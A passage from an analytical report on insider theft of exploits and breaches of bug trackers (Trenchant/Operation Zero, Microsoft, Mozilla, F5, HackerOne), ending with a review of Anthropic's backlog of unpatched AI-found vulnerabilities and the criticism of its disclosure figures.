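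Williams kept selling after he recognised his own code in the hands of a South Korean broker and knew that the FBI was investigating. He delivered the eighth item a few days before meeting agents on 2 July 2025. At that meeting he told them that the thief was most likely somebody with access to the secure network who had copied the files to an external device, as he had done. On 6 August the agents showed him his contracts and payment records, and he confessed. Zero Day reported this sequence of events.

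### What the stolen exploits were worth, and who got them

Prosecutors put Trenchant's loss at $35 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* does not explain the figure, though Williams admitted it, according to the department's other release that day. The figure seems to have started as Williams's own estimate, in an FBI interview, of what just two of the eight items were worth. The company's evidence about its losses is under seal. According to Zero Day, the judge ordered Williams after the sentencing to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, about a third of what prosecutors had asked for.

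Public descriptions of what he sold also differ. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) refers to eight "zero-day exploits", while the Justice Department refers to eight "cyber-exploit components". A component may be only one part of a working attack, and Trenchant sold its products both whole and in pieces. Nobody has publicly identified the eight items or the software they attacked, so outsiders cannot check whether the makers of that software know about the flaws or have fixed them.

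Prosecutors called the tools "incredibly powerful" and said they could have given access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that they were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that his client had chosen those "least likely to create harm". He added that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker, Operation Zero, would supply the Russian government. That last argument understates the risk, because Operation Zero openly advertised for customers outside NATO.

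On 24 February 2026, the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The State Department's sanctions were the first under a law aimed at people who profit from the theft of American trade secrets. One of the five was Oleg Kucherov, an alleged member of Trickbot, a Russian gang behind many ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*. The Treasury said that Kucherov had previously worked with Operation Zero but did not say that he had received any of Trenchant's tools.

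The Treasury said the broker had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" but did not name the user, according to MeriTalk, a US government technology publication. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US Attorney in Washington said that hostile hackers had probably used the exploits against "numerous unsuspecting victims", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. In their sentencing memorandum, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), prosecutors said only that buyers "could have" used the tools against any kind of victim, civilian or military. No public court document names a victim.

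### Did the Coruna iPhone kit come from Trenchant?

In March 2026 Google described an exploit kit called Coruna that may show what happened to some of Trenchant's work. The kit contained 23 iPhone exploits, combined into five chains, each of which could take over a phone that visited a malicious web page. The chains worked on iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023, but not on later ones.

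Google had first seen parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using them. That summer, a group Google suspected of spying for Russia used the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites. Later in the year, criminals in China put it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google did not name Trenchant, and it did not know how the kit had passed from one user to the next, though it thought the pattern pointed to a market in second-hand exploits.

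TechCrunch reported that two former Trenchant employees said the company had developed at least part of Coruna. If they were right, Williams's sales would be an obvious way for it to have reached Russia. He dealt with a Russian broker from 2022 to 2025, and the broker resold at least some of what he supplied. His $2 million contract matched Operation Zero's advertised rates for phone exploits, which suggests that at least one of the eight items was for phones.

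The account linking Williams to the kit has several gaps. He sold eight components and the kit contained 23 exploits, so he could have supplied all of it only if some components held several exploits. Google also saw a surveillance company's customer using parts of the kit before it saw the suspected Russian group using it, and nobody has explained how that customer got them. Two of the exploits used flaws that had already appeared in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. An attacker might have learned about the flaws by capturing that campaign's exploits in use or by reading Kaspersky's research.

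The courts have established that Williams stole eight items and sold them to Operation Zero, and the US government officially says the broker resold some of them. Google's evidence shows that spies and then criminals used the Coruna kit. The claim that Trenchant built it comes mainly from anonymous former employees. The claim that Williams supplied it to Russia is plausible, but it is inferred from timing and no court has tested it.

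### How the two insiders compare

| | Joshua Schulte, CIA | Peter Williams, Trenchant |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, according to prosecutors | Revenge | Money |
| Access | Developer and former administrator | "Super user", later general manager |
| Theft | One evening in April 2016 | Repeated thefts, 2022 to 2025 |
| Owner's first warning | WikiLeaks, after about 10 months | The FBI, after about 30 months |
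| From that warning to suspect | Within the month | About 10 months to a confession |
| Destination | The public | A Russian broker and at least one further buyer |
| Prison sentence | 40 years, including other crimes | 87 months |

Schulte's managers knew about the quarrel and had caught him misusing his privileges days or weeks before the theft. An immediate check for open sessions on the server might have stopped him. Trenchant had much less warning about Williams. He said he had suffered from depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant while stealing from it, and that he wanted a more luxurious life. A well-paid executive who takes expensive holidays does not look suspicious, and a pay rise would probably not have removed the temptation.

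Schulte and Williams both stole exploits that were kept off the internet. That defence stops most outsiders, but both networks let someone with privileged access carry files out of the building. Schulte had to restore privileges he had lost and erase evidence of what he had done. Williams had legitimate access until the end and could see the logs that might have exposed him. He also oversaw the inquiry, so better logs would have helped Trenchant only if someone who did not report to him had been reading them.

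The thefts differed mainly in how easily they could be detected, as the CIA's task force had predicted when it wrote that the agency might never have noticed a quiet theft for a foreign state. The CIA learned of its loss when the files were published, and their contents helped narrow down when and where somebody had copied them. Publication also let companies such as Cisco start repairing their products. Trenchant depended on somebody spotting its code on a foreign market, and the warning identified only part of what was missing. The NSA had even less to detect when Harold Martin and Nghia Hoang Pho took its files home, because neither had a proven buyer or publisher.

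The Justice Department charged Schulte under the laws that protect national defence information. It charged Williams with two counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years, and prosecutors later asked for nine years in total. Trenchant's exploits were for intelligence agencies, but they legally counted as commercial property because they belonged to a company.

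## Have thieves gone after bug reports that were waiting to be fixed?

Schulte and Williams stole hacking tools that their employers had built. Other thieves have gone after records kept so that flaws can be fixed. Intruders have accessed such records at Microsoft, Mozilla and the network equipment maker F5. An employee of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, misused reports they were supposed to check. Microsoft also found that one of the security firms it briefs before releasing patches had leaked that information, and it later suspected another leak. Of these companies, only Mozilla has said it believes an attacker used a stolen report against its users.

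### What a bug tracker gives a thief

Software makers record faults in bug trackers, databases with an entry for each fault that is updated until someone fixes it. An entry for a security flaw usually includes the flaw's location in the program, the steps to trigger it and a severity rating. It may also include a file that crashes the program. Programmers need these details to repair the flaw and test the repair, but an attacker can use them to build an exploit.

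A bug tracker also saves an attacker much of the searching, because the maker's staff have already picked out the bugs that matter. A thief can go straight to the highest-rated entries, and the repair notes show roughly how much time is left before each bug is fixed. Palo Alto Networks researchers made this point about F5, writing that stolen details of flaws with no public patch "could accelerate the creation of exploits" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Spent a Year-Plus Inside F5 Systems*, 2025).

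Software makers know the risk and restrict access to these reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has a policy of marking them as security-sensitive and showing the full details only to a known group of people. That group still has to include the people who check the reports and write and test the fixes, and a thief can get in through any of their accounts.

### Microsoft's bug database, 2013

In early 2013 a skilled group of hackers broke into several large technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter. They used a flaw in Java to infect employees' Macs, then moved into the company networks. Microsoft said on 22 February that it had found a similar intrusion on "a small number of computers" and had no evidence that it affected customer data.

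The statement did not mention that the hackers had also got into the database Microsoft used to track bugs in its own software, which described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products. The public learned of this in October 2017, when five former employees described the break-in for Reuters' *BACK IN 2013* (2017). They said little more than a password had protected the database. After the break-in, Microsoft cut the database off from the corporate network and required a second form of authentication.

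The former employees thought Microsoft had probably fixed the flaws within months. Until then, anyone with the list had what Eric Rosenbach, a senior Pentagon cyber official at the time, called a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers. Rosenbach first learned of the break-in from Reuters.

To check whether anybody was using the stolen information, Microsoft compared the dates when flaws entered the database and were patched with the dates of attacks on other organisations. Attackers had used some of the flaws, but the company concluded that they could have learned about them elsewhere, which helped it justify keeping quiet about the theft.

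Three of the five former employees said the study had too little data to rule out misuse. It relied on the automatic reports that Windows sends when a program crashes, and a good exploit does not usually crash its target. Computers holding sensitive government information are also the least likely to send such reports. Two current employees said that Microsoft stood by its conclusion, but the argument that attackers could have learned of a flaw elsewhere applies to almost any flaw, because others can always find it independently.

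Researchers have given the group several names, including Morpho and Wild Neutron, and disagree about whether a government was behind it. In May 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the NSA's loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. By then, Microsoft had kept its own loss quiet for four years. Unlike the NSA, which was keeping EternalBlue to use, Microsoft was repairing its flaws, but its customers had also spent months at a risk that nobody had told them about.

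### Mozilla's 185 restricted reports, 2015

Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla, is mostly public, with a restricted section for security flaws. On 4 September 2015 Mozilla (2015) announced that somebody had stolen information from the restricted section. The thief had the password of a user with access to it, who had apparently reused that password on another website that was breached. The earliest confirmed access was in September 2014, and there were some signs of access a year earlier.

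Mozilla's logs recorded which entries the thief had opened and when, so it could describe the loss much more precisely than Microsoft could. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), the thief read 185 restricted entries. Mozilla had restricted 110 of them for reasons unrelated to software security, such as confidential business information. Another 22 described minor flaws and 53 described severe ones. Most of the severe flaws were no longer useful:

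| Time between the thief reading the entry and the fix | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Firefox already had the fix | 43 |
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

The last row is the most worrying because Mozilla took 335 days to fix that flaw after the thief read about it. Mozilla had fixed everything on the list by 27 August 2015, so if the confirmed dates are right, the thief must have read about the flaw in September 2014, almost as soon as the access began.

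The flaw an attacker is known to have used was one of the short-lived ones. On 5 August 2015 a user told Mozilla that an advertisement on a Russian news site was attacking Firefox. The attack searched visitors' computers for sensitive files and sent them to a server that appeared to be in Ukraine. Mozilla released a fix the next morning, according to Mozilla's *Firefox exploit found in the wild* (2015).

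Mozilla later said that the thief had read about this flaw less than 36 days before the fix, so no earlier than the first days of July. The security company ESET (2015) found that the server hosting the attack had been online since 27 July. If it carried the exploit from the start, the attacker was using the flaw less than four weeks after reading the report. That pace is plausible for somebody working from a good description, since the professional exploit developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit.

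Mozilla wrote only that it believes the thief used the stolen report. Somebody else could have found the same flaw independently in the same month, but that seems unlikely. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had used the other nine unfixed flaws.

Neither of Mozilla's accounts gives the date it discovered the theft. When Mozilla announced it, a version of Firefox that fixed all the stolen flaws had been available for eight days, so the news gave attackers nothing to use against people who had updated. Mozilla also required two-factor authentication for everyone with access to restricted entries, and reduced the number of people with access and what each could see.

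### F5's source code and unfixed flaws, 2025

F5 makes BIG-IP, a set of devices and programs that large organisations place in front of their applications to distribute traffic and control access. Its customers include 85 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted more than 600,000 machines reachable from the internet through a BIG-IP system. A flaw in BIG-IP is therefore valuable to spies for much the same reason as the firewall flaws in the Shadow Brokers' first release.

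F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a government had been in its network. F5 told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025), dated 15 October, that the hackers had reached the systems where it develops BIG-IP and stores its engineers' notes. They had taken part of the source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files described how particular customers had set up their equipment.

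F5 disclosed the theft 67 days after discovering it, partly because the US Justice Department determined on 12 September that the company had grounds to delay telling the public. The delay left customers unaware of flaws that the thieves already knew about. But an earlier announcement without patches would have given the thieves a reason to hurry, and customers could have done little except restrict access to their devices. F5 released its patches on the day it disclosed the theft.

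The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive the same day. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), for companies that provide cloud services to the government, quotes the directive's warning of an "imminent threat to federal networks using F5 devices and software". Agencies had until 22 October to install the patches, check whether the devices' control panels were exposed to the internet, and disconnect equipment that F5 no longer supported. CISA was as concerned about the source code as about the list of flaws, because someone who can read the code can look for flaws that F5 has not found yet.

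The fullest account of the break-in comes from anonymous people whom F5 had briefed, in a story that Claims Journal (2025) carried. They said the hackers got in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet, contrary to the advice F5 gives its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. Companies often delete their logs after about a year to save money, so by then the evidence of a break-in may be gone. People familiar with the matter blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless, and F5 has referred only to a "nation-state threat actor".

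In October 2025 F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or that would let an outsider run code on a device. A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) confirmed that the thieves had seen information about high-severity flaws, which the new patches fixed. It said F5 had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them.

F5 underestimated one of the flaws it published on the day it disclosed the theft. It had classed the flaw as a way to knock a device out of service, but in late March 2026 it raised the severity score to 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker could use the flaw to run code on the device without logging in. CISA warned that attackers were already doing so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). The October patch had fixed the flaw, so customers who installed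 it before the attacks began were safe.

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) says that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data" to develop this exploit. That may be right, but Beazley gives no evidence. F5 has not said that the flaw was in the stolen files, and since October anyone has been able to find what F5 changed by comparing the patched code with the old version. An attack before 15 October 2025 could not have come from studying the patch, but nobody has published the date of the first attack.

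F5's reassurance was limited because it rested on the company's own severity ratings. A skilled attacker may have understood the flaw better than F5 did, as with the BUSBY exploit, which a public database listed as only a crash. About a year after the disclosure, F5 patched another BIG-IP flaw that unknown attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM*. A thief might find a zero-day like this one by reading stolen source code, but no public evidence connects it to the theft.

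### An employee at HackerOne

Companies that lack the staff to check every bug report often pay a firm such as HackerOne to do it. Independent researchers send their reports to HackerOne, and its employees triage them. On 22 June 2022 a customer asked HackerOne to investigate a report that had come from outside the platform. The sender had used threatening language, and the flaw was suspiciously similar to one a researcher had already reported through HackerOne.

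HackerOne disclosed on 1 July that an employee who triaged bug reports for many customers had been copying the reports since early April and sending them to the affected companies under a false name to collect a second bounty. HackerOne identified the person within a day from its access logs, because only one employee had opened all of the copied reports. It dismissed the employee and contacted seven customers that had heard from the false account.

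The harm was small, because the known recipients were the companies that needed to fix the flaws. But the employee had access to unfixed flaws in many companies' products and could have offered them to an exploit broker instead. The scheme came to light because the employee sent the stolen reports to those companies, the only people who could recognise them. A broker's customers, like those who bought what Williams stole, would have had no reason to complain.

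### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes the patches, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program. Criminals study each patch to work out what it fixes, so the advance notice is meant to let makers of antivirus software and firewalls have their defences ready when the patch comes out. However, the details can leak from any company in the programme.

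One leak is certain. In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Within days, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code from the proof of concept he had submitted with his report. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its programme for sharing flaw details with security companies because the firm had broken the programme's confidentiality agreement. The leaked code only crashed computers, and the patch was already out, so the leak mainly saved attackers the work of finding the flaw by studying the patch.

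The evidence for a second leak of Microsoft's bug reports, in 2025, is weaker, but more was at stake. In May a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft scheduled the patch for 8 July and notified its partners in stages from 24 June. It later found that attackers had been trying to exploit SharePoint since 7 July, the day before the patch. The patch proved incomplete, and by late July attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

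Bloomberg reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the bug-buying programme that ran the contest, thought a leak was the most likely explanation. The attacks of 7 July came before the patch, so the attackers cannot have learned of the flaws by studying it. They might still have found the flaws on their own or stolen the details from someone else. The leak theory also accounts only for the early attacks, because anyone could examine the faulty patch by the time of the later wave.

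In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those partners would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. A Chinese regulation from 2021 gives companies 48 hours to report flaws in their products to a ministry, so a partner might legally pass on what it knows. Microsoft did not say whether its investigation had found a leak. The limits make sense either way, but they leave honest security firms in those countries less time to protect their customers.

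### How a stolen backlog differs from stolen exploits

A backlog of bug reports takes more work to use than the files Williams sold, so most criminals could not use one unless the thief passed on finished exploits. The Mozilla case suggests that a skilled attacker can do that work in only a few weeks.

A backlog also loses its value to a thief faster than a stockpile does, because its owner is trying to fix everything on it. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 severe Firefox flaws when the thief read about them, and it fixed seven of the other ten within 36 days. The NSA, by contrast, used EternalBlue for more than five years. A stolen flaw still works against users who haven't installed the update, but by then other attackers can learn about it from the patch.

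Lasting access to a bug tracker can be worth far more to a thief than any single copy of it, because new reports arrive as old bugs are fixed. The Mozilla thief was still reading new entries about ten months after the first confirmed access, and F5's hackers had a way into the network for well over a year.

Backlogs of unfixed bugs cover more software than exploit stockpiles do, probably including a lot that no government would have paid to attack. Exploit sellers build what their customers ask for, whereas a software maker's tracker covers all of its products, and a bounty company's reports cover the products of many firms. A thief trying to get into one particular organisation is therefore more likely to find a bug in software that the organisation uses by searching a backlog.

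More people can usually see a backlog, too. An exploit seller may have three or four customers, and all of them want the flaw to stay secret. A bug report passes from its finder to the people who triage it, the developers who fix it and sometimes partner firms that need a warning. The outside reviewers who check the flaws that Anthropic's models find are in much the same position as HackerOne's staff. Cutting these people off would slow the fixes and keep the flaws useful to a thief for longer.

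### Why the lack of known attacks is weak evidence

Microsoft found no proof of misuse after its break-in, Mozilla found none for nine of its ten open flaws, and F5 saw none in the first weeks after its disclosure. These findings make large-scale attacks unlikely. Somebody would have noticed a worm like WannaCry, and a user's complaint exposed the advertisement on the Russian news site within about ten days.

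They reveal much less about attacks on a few carefully chosen targets, which is how a government would probably use such a list. Few people see an attack of that kind, and the victim may never discover it. Microsoft's crash reports were especially likely to miss it. F5 based its assurances in October 2025 on its "available logs", and if the hackers did wait for older logs to expire, the records of their first moves may no longer exist.

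Even when an attack is known, researchers can seldom tell where the attacker learned about the flaw. Hacking Team's exploits contained function names and log messages that researchers could recognise in other people's attacks. A written report leaves no such trace, because each thief writes new code from it. Auriemma recognised his work in 2012 only because the leaker had copied his data unchanged.

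The owners also have reasons not to look too hard for misuse, since proof of it would bring lawsuits and angry customers. The public knows about Microsoft's study only from what current and former employees told Reuters, so outsiders cannot check it. Mozilla could name the flaw the thief had probably used because it had a complete record of what the thief had read, and a user reported the attack soon enough for Mozilla to match the dates.

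## What do frontier AI developers know about unpatched flaws?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, had a list of 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Like Mozilla's restricted bug reports, these findings are meant to get flaws fixed. But Mozilla was repairing its own browser, whereas Anthropic has to wait for the maintainers of 680 separate projects, many of whom are volunteers.

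Anthropic's backlog is the best documented, but other developers also use AI to find flaws. OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and repair flaws, TechInformed reported. Google and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, have offered a scanner called OSS-Fuzz for other people's software since 2016, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Any such programme produces reports of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so questions about Anthropic's backlog apply to Google and OpenAI as well.

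### From a scan to a patch

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found more than 500 flaws in open-source code with Claude Opus 4.6, a model it sold to the public. The number grew much faster with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too capable at hacking for general release. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

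Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. A model reads the code and produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes some of these to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the fault, triages it and writes a report for the maintainer. The maintainer then has to write and release a patch.

Anthropic also sends some candidate flaws straight to maintainers without an outside check. In May it said it did this when maintainers asked, but the wording on the November dashboard no longer limits the practice to those cases. Coopersmith (2026) explained in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, that when Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed", it means it has told the maintainer, not the public.

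| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

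People are the slowest part of this process. According to *Project Glasswing*, an update Anthropic published on 22 May 2026, some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The update put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that presumably covers only flaws already patched, which were then 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

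On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to participating projects without human review. The company wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models found. The service leaves the checking to maintainers, so Anthropic recommends it only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

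### The partners found far more

On 6 October CNA reported that Anthropic's Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

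The 129,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found should be counted separately from Anthropic's 37,966 candidates. The partners' flaws are verified, and many are in their own products, so the records are in their bug trackers. Anthropic had to survey its partners to learn the total, which suggests that it does not keep a full list. A thief who broke into Anthropic's disclosure system would therefore probably not get all 129,000, and would have to break into many well-defended companies to collect them.

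Partners can also fix flaws in their own code faster than Anthropic can get open-source maintainers to fix theirs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's paid scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By comparison, Anthropic knew of 97 patches for the open-source flaws it had reported over several months. Anthropic attributed the difference to businesses fixing their own code.

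Many organisations now know about some of these flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the original 50 or so, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that partners no longer have to keep what they find within the group. It also said that Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, on Mythos's findings in financial infrastructure.

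### How the unpatched backlog tripled

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws and knew of patches for 97, which left 1,499 with no known patch. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, which left 4,458. The number of known patches grew more than sixfold in those 164 days, but there were many more new reports than new patches, so the number of reported flaws with no known patch roughly tripled.

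Over those 164 days, Anthropic's list grew by about 91 candidates a day. The company sent out about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. Patching sped up, and the share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the company still sent out reports about seven times as fast as it learned of patches.

Many candidates have not been reported to the people who could fix them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its list at the pace of its first 60 days (Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The same calculation for the candidates still unreported in November gives roughly three to four years, depending on whether one counts reports later found to be duplicates. Garrity acknowledged that many candidates might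 be ruled out in triage, so the real wait could be much shorter.

### Why 4,458 is a rough figure

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check and warns that they may contain false positives, so some of the 4,458 without a known patch may not be vulnerabilities. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that an outside firm had reviewed, 1,233 reviewed flaws would still have no known patch.

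Anthropic has also changed how it counts. The May figures covered only flaws that Mythos Preview had found, while the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total was lower, at 3,225, because the company had found that many of its reports described the same bugs and stopped counting the duplicates. The May total probably included some duplicates too, in which case the real backlog grew by more than the difference between the May and November totals.

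The dashboard probably undercounts patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these silent fixes but may miss some. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if users have not installed it, so the 629 patched flaws may still be useful to attackers. WannaCry, for example, spread through the flaw behind EternalBlue after Microsoft had released a patch.

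Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude estimated. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings rated by both it and a maintainer as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. In May the outside firms had agreed with 62.4 percent of Claude's high or critical ratings. A maintainer with limited time may reasonably leave a minor flaw unpatched for years.

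The 4,458 also leaves out flaws that the outside firms have confirmed but Anthropic has not reported. Anthropic says there are many of these because it lacks the capacity to report them all. In May it had 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical waiting to be reported. The November dashboard doesn't give an equivalent number, but the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings and Anthropic had reported 1,862 after review, a gap of 4,147. Some of that gap will be duplicates, flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, or flaws that Anthropic reported by the direct route. The unreported flaws would be among the most useful entries to a thief, since a specialist has checked them and the maintainer doesn't yet know about them.

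### What is in a record, and who has a copy

Anthropic publishes the format of its records. Each record gives the project, the code version, the flaw's location and type, severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, a description, technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The proof of concept is a separate file, and the record includes its fingerprint so that somebody can later check that the file hasn't changed. Some of these fields may be empty.

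Even the public title of one flaw in nginx, a program that runs many websites, gives the function, the source file, the line number (703) and the kind of web request that triggers the error. Anybody who had read it before nginx's developers fixed the flaw would have known exactly where to look. Most entries in the exploit broker's catalogue that leaked from Hacking Team were far vaguer.

Some reports include more than a proof of concept. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for many of the flaws it found, and Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, said that an attached exploit lets an engineer verify a report right away. It would save a thief the same work. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its records come with a working exploit, and most of the 37,966 candidates probably don't. BUSBY's 207 finished exploits were a far smaller collection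 but much closer to ready for use.

Different people hold different parts of Anthropic's backlog:

| Who | What they may hold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Potentially the whole list, including candidates nobody has checked |
| The six outside firms | The findings they review, with their own notes and severity ratings |
| A project's maintainers | The reports on their own software |
| An outside coordinator | Reports that a maintainer has not answered, which Anthropic's policy is to pass on after 30 days |

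Each maintainer knows about a few flaws, and each of the six firms knows about some of the 6,376 findings they have reviewed between them, but only Anthropic has the full set. About 28,000 candidates have been neither reviewed nor sent to maintainers, so probably nobody outside the company has examined them. Anthropic's reviewers start with the findings that look most serious, so the 94 percent they confirm is not a good guide to the rest. But if only half of the remaining candidates are real, Anthropic has notes on about 14,000 flaws that it has not reported to maintainers.

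Maintainers' email also contains copies. OSS Scanner emails its first reports to a project as a bundle, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Someone who broke into a maintainer's mailbox might find many reports on that project's software, though not the rest of Anthropic's list.

### How Anthropic proves it has found a flaw without revealing it

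Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, because it wants credit for its findings before it can safely describe them. It uses a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, which turns a document of any length into a string of 128 characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

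Anthropic writes up a finding in a fixed format, computes its hash and posts the hash in a public ledger. The format specifies the order of the fields and the spacing, because even an extra space would change the hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the full record, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic had that exact text when it posted the hash.

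Until Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, its ledger entry shows only the hash and a date. Afterwards the entry also shows the status, severity and date of discovery, but the project's name stays hidden until the disclosure period ends. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. A reader could see that Anthropic knew of many serious flaws but not which software they were in.

A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, since Anthropic could hash a mistaken report. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the day the entry first appeared. The ledger could also help a thief sell stolen records, because a buyer could hash a record and confirm that it came from Anthropic.

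### What the critics say about the numbers

Bruce Schneier, who had criticised the NSA for hoarding flaws, responded to the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic could hardly publish details of unpatched flaws, but it could have said more about how it counted them. The hashes do not answer Schneier's objection until Anthropic publishes the records behind them.

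Garrity has been checking those records as they appear. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixed flaws in the November ledger, 15 of them new since September, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches. He also found that Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and he questioned how its rate of confirmed findings could have risen from 90.8 to 94.2 percent in the meantime.

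Timing may explain some of the gap between 217 and 629. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so the ledger would lag behind the dashboard. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches when Garrity looked in early September, more than 45 days before 2 November. The ledger should have shown most of those by 2 November, unless Anthropic had extended the wait for many of them. Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on Garrity's analysis before the article came out.

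Garrity's point about the confirmation rate is weaker. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the rate can rise while duplicates accumulate. It is a reasonable measure of how often the models report bugs that don't exist, but it is little help in judging how many new and important flaws they find. Not all of the 419 withdrawn entries were mistakes, because Anthropic withdraws an entry and creates a new one whenever it edits the details.

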